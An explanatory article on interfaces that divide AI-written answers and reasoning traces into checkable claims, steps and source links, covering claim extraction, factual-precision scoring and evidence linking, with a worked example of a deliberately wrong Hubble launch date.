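# Interfaces that divide AI answers and reasoning into claims and steps a reader can check

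## What are navigable units in AI text and reasoning?

A navigable unit is a piece of AI-written text that a reader can select and inspect on its own. It can be a claim, a step in a chain of reasoning, or a link from a sentence to the source that is supposed to support it. Researchers began to build interfaces from these units after chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, because people were receiving long, fluent answers with no convenient way to check them.

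A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. This process doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Many products therefore retrieve passages from the web or a collection of documents and give them to the model, along with the user's question, to use in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model sources to cite, but the answer can still contain errors. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a study of an interface for questions about scientific papers, points to statements that the sources do not support and relevant findings that the answer leaves out.

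Newer models can also write a reasoning trace, a long internal chain of thought, before they respond to the user (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of the trace, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. Whether the steps in a trace are correct is a separate question from whether the trace reflects what produced the answer.

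A reader who wants to check such text has to decide where to start, with little help from the text itself. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual presentation a "wall of text", in which finding an error in one intermediate step means parsing several sentences and mentally reconstructing the reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors, and the users disagreed about where to start. Some looked first at the plan, others at the key assumptions or results, and at least one looked for errors where the trace repeated itself. Four said they could not trace premises to conclusions. Length makes this harder, and the thirteen traces that Chen and colleagues later labelled sentence by sentence averaged about 156 sentences each (2,030 in total).

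Errors are also sparse, and they appear in the same confident tone as the true claims around them. The news site AIgazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for the earlier model GPT-5.2, reported that about 0.8 percent of the model's claims were incorrect but that 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are second-hand, and an AI grader produced the originals. The two rates are still roughly consistent. If each claim independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being false, an answer with seven or eight claims has about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one false claim.

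### Claims, links and steps

A unit is any piece of AI output that an interface lets the reader select and inspect separately. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Designers usually aim for atomic claims, which assert one thing each, so that a reader can accept one and reject another. A provenance link connects a piece of generated text to the source passage said to support it, though the passage may not actually do so.

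A step is one move in a reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues treat every sentence of a trace as a step, but only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences in their thirteen traces could be checked. Many steps, such as "Let us consider this approach", organise the work and contain no claim. Steps also depend on earlier steps, which are called their premises. A premise graph is a diagram that connects each step to its premises.

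Chen and colleagues explain their system with a question about the Hubble Space Telescope, and a sentence adapted from it shows how the kinds of unit differ:

> The Hubble Space Telescope, launched by NASA in 1992, had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025.

The sentence reads well as plain text. A reader is likely to pass over the launch date because it is in a subordinate clause, and the number at the end is the result of a calculation and looks like one. A footnote to a NASA page would make the sentence look more credible, whether or not the page supported it.

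NASA's *Eye on Infinity*, an article for the telescope's anniversary in April 2025, does not agree. Divided into atomic claims, each with its own source passage, the sentence comes apart like this:

| Claim | What the NASA article reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope. | The space shuttle Discovery carried it into orbit. | Supported |
| The launch took place in 1992. | The launch took place on April 24, 1990. | Contradicted |
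| By 2025 Hubble had been in orbit for 33 years. | Hubble had been in orbit for 35 years in April 2025. | Contradicted |

Dividing the sentence also separates claims that it runs together. NASA's *April 24 Marks a Triumphant Ten Years in Space for Hubble* (2000) records that the crew released the telescope into orbit the day after the launch, so "launched" and "in orbit" are separate claims with different dates. The one-day gap doesn't affect a count of years, but a checker can notice it only once the two claims are separated.

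What the table does not give is any connection between its two false rows. A reader who corrects 1992 to 1990 and stops there is left with a telescope that went up in 1990 and had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025. The same content as linked steps looks different:

1. Hubble was launched in 1992. (A recalled fact, with no premise. False.)
2. 2025 − 1992 = 33. (Uses step 1. The subtraction is valid.)
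3. So Hubble had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025. (Uses steps 1 and 2. It follows from them, and it is false.)

The error now has one origin and a path to the conclusion. Step 2 contains no mistake of its own but passes on the one in its premise. ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues' interface, marks a step that looks correct in itself but depends on a faulty premise with a green circle outlined in red. The system also checks the two types of error separately. It compares "launched in 1992" with outside evidence and checks whether the subtraction follows from its premise. A reader who checked only the logic would find no error in the Hubble trace. The steps omit NASA's part in the launch because the calculation doesn't use it, so the list above would not have exposed an error in that claim.

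### What a reader can do with a unit

Such an interface divides the text into pieces and provides operations on them. Five of these operations recur across systems.

*Selecting* a unit singles it out from its surroundings. When a reader clicks a claim in PaperTrail, the interface greys out the rest of the answer except the evidence supporting that claim. *Expanding* a unit shows detail that the interface had hidden, such as the evidence under a claim or the full wording behind a summary. *Following* a link takes the reader to what it connects to. In PaperTrail, the click that selects a claim also highlights the matching claim from the source paper in a panel on the right, and the reader can open the paper itself from a list of references.

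The remaining two, *filtering* and *tracing back*, apply mostly to reasoning traces. Filtering hides every unit except those of a chosen type or importance. Tracing back means moving from a conclusion to its premises, then to their premises, until there are none left to follow. One of Chen and colleagues' participants, a mathematics undergraduate with little knowledge of AI, used both on a trace of 97 steps. She filtered the display down to the final answer and saw from its red outline that an earlier error had affected it. She then followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model wrote that it had to borrow one from the thousands but didn't reduce the thousands digit. If she had read from the top, she would first have had to read a lot of correct arithmetic, along with several passages where the model was trying to repair the effects of its error.

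Filtering can hide errors. If a display of the Hubble trace showed only calculations, readers would see the valid subtraction but not the false date.

### From diagrams of answers to claims and steps

Authors linked pieces of text by hand long before language models existed. Recent work starts with software that automatically links pieces of text a model has just written. An early example is *Graphologue* (Jiang, Rayan and colleagues, 2023), which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers were more concerned with making answers easier to read than easier to check. Ten people who explored a topic with ChatGPT found its answers wordy and hard to navigate, and one said they lacked any visual hierarchy.

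Graphologue prompts GPT-4 to tag its own answer as it writes. GPT-4 gives each item in the answer an identifier, so that "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", "AI systems" and a later "It" all count as the same item. GPT-4 also tags each relationship between items and rates its importance as high or low. Software removes the tags from the visible text and uses them to draw a diagram of nodes and lines while the answer is still arriving. By default, the diagram includes only high-importance relationships. The reader can collapse branches, merge the diagrams of separate paragraphs, or point at a node to highlight the corresponding text.

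Graphologue already supports several of the operations described above, but it lacks a unit that can be true or false. A node such as "seismic waves" is not a claim. The labelled line between two nodes comes closer to one, but Graphologue attaches no evidence to it. Jiang and colleagues measured tagging accuracy on answers about fifty topics. After a round of automatic correction, the F-score, which combines the share of tags that are right with the share of taggable things that the model caught, was 97 percent for items and 92 percent for relationships. These scores measure only how accurately the diagram represents the text. If the text wrongly linked "Hubble" to "1992", a diagram that did the same would count as a perfect extraction. The user test didn't ask participants to find mistakes either. Seven experienced ChatGPT users spent twenty minutes preparing an imaginary lecture on topics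 they already knew fairly well, and reported that the diagrams helped them grasp how concepts connected.

By 2025 reasoning traces had become common, and designers began displaying them as graphs. Chen and colleagues cite Hippo, ReasonGraph and iGraph as examples, and object that all three leave readers to find errors in the original wording. Their own 2026 system, ReasonDiag, automatically flags suspicious steps as suggestions for a person to confirm. The objection is a little unfair to iGraph, because Zhou and colleagues, who developed it, did test it on finding errors. They took solutions to school mathematics problems, most with a planted mistake, and displayed the same reasoning in four forms: ordinary paragraphs, text that advances one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, and the graph. PaperTrail, also from 2026, works on claims instead of steps. It divides both the answer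 and the source papers into claims and matches them, so it can list relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted. Dividing only the answer could not produce this list, because the omitted claims do not appear in it.

### Trust, reliance and finding the error

User studies of these systems do not all measure the same thing. Trust is the confidence people report in a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they accept, edit or reject its output, and over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong. Trust can change without a measurable change in reliance. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experiment, 26 researchers and engineers reported less trust in the model after using PaperTrail than after using an interface with ordinary source links, but the amount of the AI's draft they kept did not differ significantly.

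The measure of reliance in that experiment needs some care. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the draft with the participant's edited version and computed

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits ÷ length of the longer version),

after dropping common words such as "the" and "by". The Hubble sentence has ten words left once those are gone. A reader who changes 1992 to 1990 and 33 to 35 has made two edits and corrected everything, for a reliance of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. In a draft of about 300 words, the length the participants worked on, the same two corrections would barely move the figure, and someone who polished the style and kept both errors could easily come out as less reliant. So a high value means that most of the draft survived. It amounts to over-reliance only if what survived was wrong.

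Judging whether an answer is correct is also different from localising its error, which means naming the exact claim or step that is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured both by asking participants to mark each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, to type in the step where it failed. The second measure was needed because nine of the ten solutions each participant saw contained an error, so someone who marked all ten incorrect without reading them would have scored 90 percent on judgement. Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of more appropriate reliance, but this stretches the term, since participants inspected the solutions and never had to use one. Chen and colleagues add a further task, explaining why the step is wrong. One of their participants found that this still took a "fair amount of reasoning" even with the faulty step on screen.

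A reader who objects that 33 years cannot be right in the Hubble sentence has judged it correctly, but if they then blame the subtraction, they have failed to localise the error. The correct location also depends on which units are on the screen. Two claims in the table are false, and a checker could fairly name either, but only one of the linked steps introduces an error. A researcher has to decide which answer counts as correct before scoring anyone. Zhou and colleagues could do so because their dataset already labelled the erroneous step in each faulty solution.

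## How is an answer divided into separate claims?

Different software divides the same answer into different claims. Most systems use an extractor, a language model instructed to turn an answer into a list of claims. Its tasks are to select the sentences that assert something checkable, resolve ambiguity, split compound sentences, rewrite each claim so that it keeps its meaning on its own (decontextualisation) and remove duplicates. Some extractors do several of these tasks in one prompt, and others skip one or two.

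### The Hubble sentence, stage by stage

*Selection.* *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extractor called Claimify that processes an answer sentence by sentence. A language model reads each sentence along with its neighbours and the user's question, then drops the sentence as uncheckable, trims it to the checkable part or keeps it whole. The Hubble sentence stays whole because the launching agency, the date and the time in orbit can all be checked. If it began "The magnificent Hubble Space Telescope", the model should remove "magnificent". Earlier extractors were less selective. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to score biographies written by language models, extracts everything, including claims nobody could verify.

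The phrase "by 2025" is ambiguous because it could mean the start or the end of that year. Counting from its actual launch in April 1990, Hubble had completed 34 years in orbit at the start of 2025 and 35 by the end. The sentence's figure of 33 is wrong on either reading, so the extractor can leave the phrase unchanged. If the figure were 34, the verdict would depend on the reading.

*Splitting* divides the sentence into the same three claims as before. At this stage, two of them read "The launch took place in 1992" and "It had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025".

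*Decontextualisation.* Those two claims are useless on their own, since a search for "It had been in orbit for 33 years" could return anything. *CREDENCE* (2026) repairs a similar case with rules. A sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and his Nobel Prize splits at the word "and", which leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". One rule flags the missing name and a repair step inserts it. The same repair turns the Hubble claims into these:

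- NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope.
- The launch of the Hubble Space Telescope took place in 1992.
- The Hubble Space Telescope had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025.

A model that rewrites a claim may correct an error that the check should catch. Its training text probably included the correct launch date, so it might write 1990 in the extracted claim, which would then pass the check while the answer still had the wrong year. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells the model to copy each claim as written, even if it looks implausible or wrong. *MedSNIP* (2026), which covers medical answers, has a similar instruction. Exact copying conflicts with decontextualising, because it also keeps the "it".

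*Duplicates.* If the answer's next sentence began "Since its launch in 1992", the extractor would produce the launch date twice, and the reader would have to check it twice. *CREDENCE* turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two claims as repeats when their similarity is at least 0.92 out of 1. The two Einstein claims score 0.41, so both stay. But claims that differ only in a date can have very similar embeddings, so a rule like this could merge a 1990 launch with a 1992 launch and hide the contradiction from the reader.

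### The precision score and what moves it

FActScore turns the list of claims into a grade for the whole answer. As Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, define it, the grade is a measure of precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

One of the three Hubble claims has support, so the sentence scores 1/3, or 33 percent. That figure depends heavily on how the extractor divides the sentence:

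| How the extractor divides the sentence | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim: the whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Two claims: "NASA launched Hubble in 1992" and "Hubble had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025" | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| The three claims listed above | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| The same three, plus "Hubble is a space telescope", "NASA has launched a telescope" and "Hubble has been in orbit" | 6 | 4 | 67% |

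No rule of grammar forbids the last row, though it looks silly. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can eventually yield "California exists". They therefore left atomicity out of their criteria for a good extractor.

The number of claims varies less between real extractors than between the rows of the table, but it still varies a lot. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. If lists of these lengths contained the same four false claims, the same biography would have a precision of 80 percent with the shorter list and 88 percent with the longer one. The false claims themselves are more useful to a reader than the percentage. Every row of the table has two false claims, except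 the row that leaves the sentence whole.

Precision also doesn't account for omissions. A model that answered only "Hubble is a space telescope" would score 100 percent. SAFE, a successor to FActScore, marks down answers that contain fewer than a target number of facts, but somebody has to choose that number.

Liu and colleagues try to make the score less dependent on how claims are split by counting qualifiers separately. They give the example that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. An extractor that keeps this as one claim gives it zero if the year is wrong. Their extractor, TriQua, stores a core fact (France, population, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers attached, so a wrong year loses only one unit out of three. On 157 biographies from ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human judgements, and two rival extractors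 did almost as well. The human scores were themselves ratios of supported atomic facts, so the test favours extractors that count in a similar way. The partial credit is also debatable, because a population figure is right only for a particular year, and it is hard to see what is correct about the core fact if the year is wrong.

### Claimify's refusal to guess

According to Metropolitansky and Larson, earlier extractors either ignored ambiguity or treated it as always resolvable from context. In a separate stage, Claimify's model looks for words with an unclear referent, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Most readers would conclude that each did one if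 the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, but they can't tell which is meant if it describes both as environmental pioneers.

Claimify extracts claims from an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on its interpretation. Otherwise, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing, even if other parts of the sentence are clear. For example, if an answer compares Hubble with a second telescope and continues, "It had been in orbit for 33 years by 2025," Claimify produces no claim if "it" could be either telescope. This avoids a confident verdict on the wrong telescope, but unless the interface displays the label, the sentence looks the same as one with nothing to check.

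Claimify also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then see which words the extractor added from the context or the user's question.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with five other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all six on GPT-4o. They first checked whether the claims followed from the source text. They found that 99.0 percent of Claimify's claims did, compared with 99.2 percent for VeriScore, 96.6 percent for SAFE and 89.1 percent for DnD, which splits and decontextualises in a single prompt.

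An extractor can score high here and still leave out claims, so the researchers also measured coverage. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Claimify matched the labels 91.8 percent of the time, and the next best method 81.6 percent. The researchers then had GPT-4o break sentences into smaller pieces of information. Claimify captured 87.6 percent of the checkable pieces, and VeriScore 56.1 percent. On this evidence, an interface built on VeriScore would leave nearly half the checkable content with no unit to select, although almost every unit it showed would be accurate. DnD captured 92.2 percent of the checkable pieces, but it also included far more uncheckable ones than Claimify did.

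In the most original part of their study, Metropolitansky and Larson tested decontextualisation, or whether a claim keeps the context it needs to be checked on its own. They wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. For example, one source sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find him opposing regulation in healthcare, and a checker would then mark the claim false. Annotators who were asked only whether the claim looks complete could miss this problem.

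With Google as the search engine, the short and full versions received different verdicts for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9 percent, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short claim didn't support the full one. For example, a page about a man who designs buildings could support the claim that somebody called Miller "has been described as an architect", even though the source described him as the architect of an immigration policy. The remaining 80.6 percent of Claimify's claims had neither problem, slightly more than the 78.2 to 78.4 percent for the other three extractors.

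The evaluation of Claimify used one dataset and one model, GPT-4o, which did the extraction and most of the grading, with hand checks on samples of about 80. Ambiguity detection, Claimify's most distinctive feature, has the least evidence behind it, because Metropolitansky and Larson leave measuring its accuracy to future work.

### How much context to put back

Too much context can also make a claim harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which claims that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the extractor restores only her name, a page about a different Ann Jansson can support the claim. If it also adds her birth date and club, a page about the right woman no longer fully supports the claim unless it gives both details. Gunjal and Durrett use the term "molecular fact" for a claim with just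 enough context to pick out one meaning. Where several rewrites would do, they prefer the one that the most documents could support.

Otherwise, an extractor working on the Hubble sentence might add the date to the claim about NASA and write "NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope, which went up in 1992". The wrong date would make the only true claim in the list false, and a reader who saw it marked in red might conclude that NASA didn't launch the telescope.

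Gunjal and Durrett measured how often this happens by taking 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generating evidence articles that left out one of the facts added in rewriting. Depending on the instructions, between 1.7 and 9.6 percent of the rewritten claims contained extra facts that could make a supported claim unsupported. A biography contains dozens of claims, so even the lower rate can misplace an error in some answers.

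The researchers also tested the opposite problem, too little context, on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7 percent for bare atomic claims, 74.7 percent for molecular facts and 76.2 percent for claims rewritten under a plain instruction to decontextualise. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, at 38.8 percent against 22.4 percent for atomic claims, but most unsupported claims still passed the check. In a manual review of 25 claims per method, they judged 52 percent of the molecular facts to be minimal, compared with only 16 percent of the plain rewrites.

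Shared names are common in this dataset by design, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary text. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that the method uses the model's memory to resolve ambiguous names, which can introduce new errors.

### When splitting helps a checker

Splitting an answer into claims often doesn't make it easier to check. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checking models, at two to four times the cost. Hu, Long and Wang tried to explain such results in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) by combining several extractors with several verifiers, the models that compare a claim with evidence. Some of their figures for balanced accuracy, where 50 is chance, are below. WICE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers from ChatGPT.

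| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, AlignScore (weak) | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WICE, MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore's method splits most finely. It gave the weak verifier a little help and cost the stronger one nine points on the same Wikipedia claims. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, which in simplified notation is:

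gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the verifier's accuracy, e is the error from retrieving evidence once, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and retrieving evidence for every part. With invented values of 5 percent for e and 15 percent for E, a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60 percent on whole texts to 80 percent on parts has a net gain of 11 points (0.68 − 0.57). A strong one that goes from 88 to 92 percent has a net loss of about 5 points (0.782 − 0.836). Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e, so the formula accounts for the pattern, but a designer can't use it to decide how finely to split a text.

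A further experiment gives a rough guide to how many claims to extract. It used 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, built from annotated Copilot answers, and made the extractor produce a set number of claims from each. For single sentences, the F-score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 at six claims, then fell back to 0.62 at nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. This is much coarser than splitting the Hubble sentence into three claims, but the level of detail that suits a verifier may not suit a person looking for a wrong date.

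In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences of news reports that bore on each one. Splitting clearly helped when each small claim came with its own evidence, but when the model received the same full set of evidence with every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. Labelling a small claim wrongly also harmed the overall verdict more than declining to judge it. The best results relied on correct labels supplied by people, which a product wouldn't have.

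Whether splitting a claim helps is still unsettled, and papers on claims about numbers report opposite results. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a gain of 31.6 percent from splitting such claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports a loss, because some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning off topic. The models in that paper also sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered its different aspects.

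Extracting claims may be less of a weak point than it was. *VetScore* (2026) examined 120 divided passages from answers about animal health and found problems in 11, including five slight shifts of meaning. Correcting them by hand changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across the whole sample. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, an interface that lists the atomic claims under each sentence. Of 30 wrong verdicts they examined, about eight came from bad claims and sixteen from failures to find the right evidence. The system ran on GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, and performed noticeably worse without the claim stage. This fits the pattern that Hu and colleagues found.

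An extractor can vary how finely it splits an answer. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed rules work poorly when sentences contain different amounts of information. *MedSNIP* uses one set of rules for consumer answers and another for clinical cases. In a consumer answer, it splits "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" into three claims. In a clinical case, it defaults to one claim per sentence and keeps a chain of causes together. However, an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to mark a compound claim as supported when the evidence covered only part of it.

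### What splitting can lose

Hu and colleagues examined cases where a verifier judged a whole text correctly but made a mistake once it was split into claims. Some claims had become vague or changed meaning. Others repeated each other or had lost the original's context and logical relations. FActScore's method tended to split text too finely, while VeriScore's tended to leave out information.

Qualifiers are easily lost when an answer is divided into claims, because a claim still reads as a complete sentence without them. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" looks complete but doesn't name the country. Losing a condition is more dangerous. If an answer says a drug is safe for patients without kidney disease and the extractor returns only "The drug is safe," a patient with kidney disease who relies on that claim could be hurt.

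Comparisons and causes are harder to preserve when a sentence is split, because they connect its parts. "Drug A lowers blood pressure more than drug B" can be split into two claims, that drug A lowers blood pressure and that drug B does, and both can be true when the comparison is false. *QuanTemp* lists comparisons among the hardest numerical claims to check, because a checker has to separate the quantities and then reason across them. Similarly, "The patient stopped the drug because it made her dizzy" can be split into the claims that she stopped the drug and that it made her dizzy, which could both be true even if she stopped because of the price. An extractor can avoid this by keeping the comparison or cause as its own claim, though that claim will be longer.

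An answer may give an overall impression that none of its sentences states. Hu and colleagues use an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, which mentions delays, budget constraints and concerns about the engine and stealth capabilities. The extractors turn these into separate claims, but a reader of the original paragraph is likely to think that the programme is in trouble. If the answer left out what had gone well, that impression could be misleading even though every claim was true, and the interface would have no claim to mark as wrong.

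### Claims too vague for a verdict

Some claims cannot be checked, however carefully they are extracted. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit posts, giving them the full post and ten automatically retrieved abstracts of randomised controlled trials for each claim. In the final round, all five experts judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgements they found no relevant abstract. Their agreement on the verdicts was close to chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement).

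Part of the problem was that nobody has run the relevant trials, some of which would be unethical. The experts also disagreed about what the claims meant. A patient with ADHD wrote that herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle", which could mean that they reduce menstrual symptoms or that they let someone skip menstruation. Another patient suggested pineapple juice for sinus problems without saying whether it should work in hours or weeks.

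Decontextualisation can make this worse. The woman asking about herbs wanted her ADHD medication to keep working through the last ten days of her cycle, and the experts thought she was wrong to blame the cycle. If an extractor chose one meaning of "regulating" and a checker found support for it, the verdict would not answer her question and would seem to confirm that her cycle was to blame.

Joseph and colleagues reply that a system can ask the user what they mean before it searches for evidence, just as a doctor who heard the claim about herbs would first find out what the patient was hoping for. If the system can't ask, it could check each plausible reading and report what it finds for each. If it finds no evidence, it should tell the user and suggest a related question that research can answer. Joseph and colleagues did not test these proposals. Their study was also small, and the automatic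 search may have missed relevant trials.

Asking a user to clarify vague wording works best when the wording is her own. Someone who typed a question about herbs and her menstrual cycle can explain what she meant. If a chatbot brought up the herbs, she has no intended meaning to explain. She can choose which interpretation to check, but that doesn't settle what the chatbot's sentence claimed.

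## How are claims linked to evidence?

After an extractor lists the claims in an answer, the reader needs a link from each claim to a source in order to check it. The model can add these links as it writes, or software can search for suitable passages afterwards, and the two methods guarantee different things.

### Links made during writing and links found later

A model that cites as it writes puts a marker such as "[2]" after a sentence, where 2 is the number of a passage it received with the question. The model generates the marker in the same way as the sentence. If the software rejects numbers that don't match any of those passages, the reader can be sure that passage 2 exists and that the model had it, but not that the model used it or that it supports the sentence.

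Symbolic references give a stronger guarantee because software copies values directly from the source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a method by Hennigen and colleagues that mixes generated text with explicit references to fields in a data source. For example, if a table has a field for Hubble's launch date, the model writes the field's name and software fills in April 24, 1990. This prevents the model from miscopying the date, but it could still choose the wrong field, such as the date of a repair mission, or put the right date in a false sentence. The method also needs data with labelled fields, and most web pages and research papers are prose.

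Software that looks for evidence after an answer is written can work with any model. In *TripleCheck*, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) make this point about their own system, which checks finished biomedical answers, and contrast it with MedGraphRAG, which consults a knowledge graph (a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases) while it produces the answer. But a later search can't show where the model got a claim. If a model wrote from memory that NASA launched Hubble, a search would find a NASA page that agrees, and the link would look the same as if the model had read the page. Kambhamettu and colleagues call such links "synthetic" for this reason. They are good enough for checking whether a claim is true, but they could mislead a developer who wants to know why the model made it.

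The source end of a link is easier to verify. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the document for its exact words before displaying it. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to pick out evidence from research papers, but their software sometimes couldn't find an excerpt because the model hadn't copied it word for word. Finding a passage doesn't establish that it supports the claim, and in most of these systems another language model makes that judgement.

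### PaperTrail's three stages

PaperTrail finds its links afterwards, in a process that Martin-Boyle and colleagues divide into three stages.

The first happens before anyone asks a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper a paragraph at a time, with ten example claims as a guide, and lists the claims it finds. Software then compares each claim's embedding with those of the paper's sentences. Sentences with a similarity above 0.75 become candidate evidence, and the sentences on either side are included as context.

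In the second stage, a language model answers the user's question with the papers in its context. A separate extraction model divides the answer into claims and identifies the evidence that the answer gives for each. Software locates each claim in the answer so that the reader can click on it.

The third stage matches the two lists. PaperTrail narrows the paper claims to those relevant to the question, first by similarity and then by asking the model to choose. The model pairs each answer claim with a paper claim that means the same thing, if there is one. Finally, software compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence in the papers and flags the answer's evidence as possibly unsupported if the similarity is below 0.55. The whole process takes about 90 seconds per question.

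In the panel of paper claims, teal cards show claims that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it omitted. A bar above them shows the proportion of each. The bar measures only coverage, so an answer that included every relevant claim but added three false ones would still have a completely teal bar. The reader would have to learn about the false claims from the flags.

The flags may not catch them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues set the 0.55 threshold by testing it on five examples. They kept it permissive to flag answers that diverge substantially from the papers without showing the reader too many warnings. But similarity scores are as poor at detecting a changed date here as they are when used to remove duplicates. A claim that a launch happened in 1992 would probably score far above 0.55 against one that says 1990. PaperTrail also has no label for a contradiction,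 so the reader would have to compare the two claims to find the difference.

The list of omissions is also incomplete. A finding appears on a red card only if it comes from a paper in the collection, the first stage extracted it, and the third stage marked it as relevant.

To test the extraction, Martin-Boyle and colleagues ran it on 50 samples from each of two datasets and compared the extracted claims with the datasets' own. An extracted claim and a dataset claim counted as a match if their similarity was above 0.9. Precision here is the share of extracted claims that matched a dataset claim, and recall is the share of dataset claims that the extractor found.

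| Dataset | Source of the reference claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | Llama-2-13B, an older language model, reading paragraphs from papers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BioClaimDetect | People marking whole sentences in biomedical abstracts | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The researchers think these precision figures are too low because neither dataset lists every atomic claim in a text. If an annotator marked the whole Hubble sentence as one claim and PaperTrail extracted three, only one of the three might be similar enough to match. Recall would be perfect but precision would be 1/3, even though the extractor had made no mistake. The researchers checked the unmatched claims by hand and found that most were valid. They attribute the lower recall on SciClaimHunt to noise in model-written claims.

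Their explanation is plausible, particularly for BioClaimDetect, where finer splitting would produce the high recall and lower precision. However, the matching could also err in the other direction and accept a claim with a changed number. The evaluation measured only extraction, not how often the third stage pairs the right claims, so the 26 people who later tried PaperTrail used links of unknown accuracy.

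### Phrases that link and citations that unfold

Traceable Text links phrases in a summary of a medical note to passages in the note. GPT-4 writes the summary, divides it into claims and matches each claim to a passage. The two texts appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in one highlights its counterpart in the other. A patient who doesn't understand a term in the note can point at it to find the plain wording in the summary.

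A link can help readers catch an error in a summary. In one example from Kambhamettu and colleagues, the summary includes a request by the doctor for additional tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked line records that the patient's hypertension is stable, with an instruction to continue as before. A reader who compares the two can see that the tests were made up. Missing links are harder to interpret, because a phrase without a highlight may be made up or the software may have failed to find its source.

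Doctors specialising in clinical informatics checked 159 links from ten notes. They judged 129 (81 percent) completely correct and 12 incorrect, mostly because the summary itself was wrong. The other 18 had slight differences in meaning. For example, one linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. An expert took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary and its links, so a hospital could hardly do this for every note.

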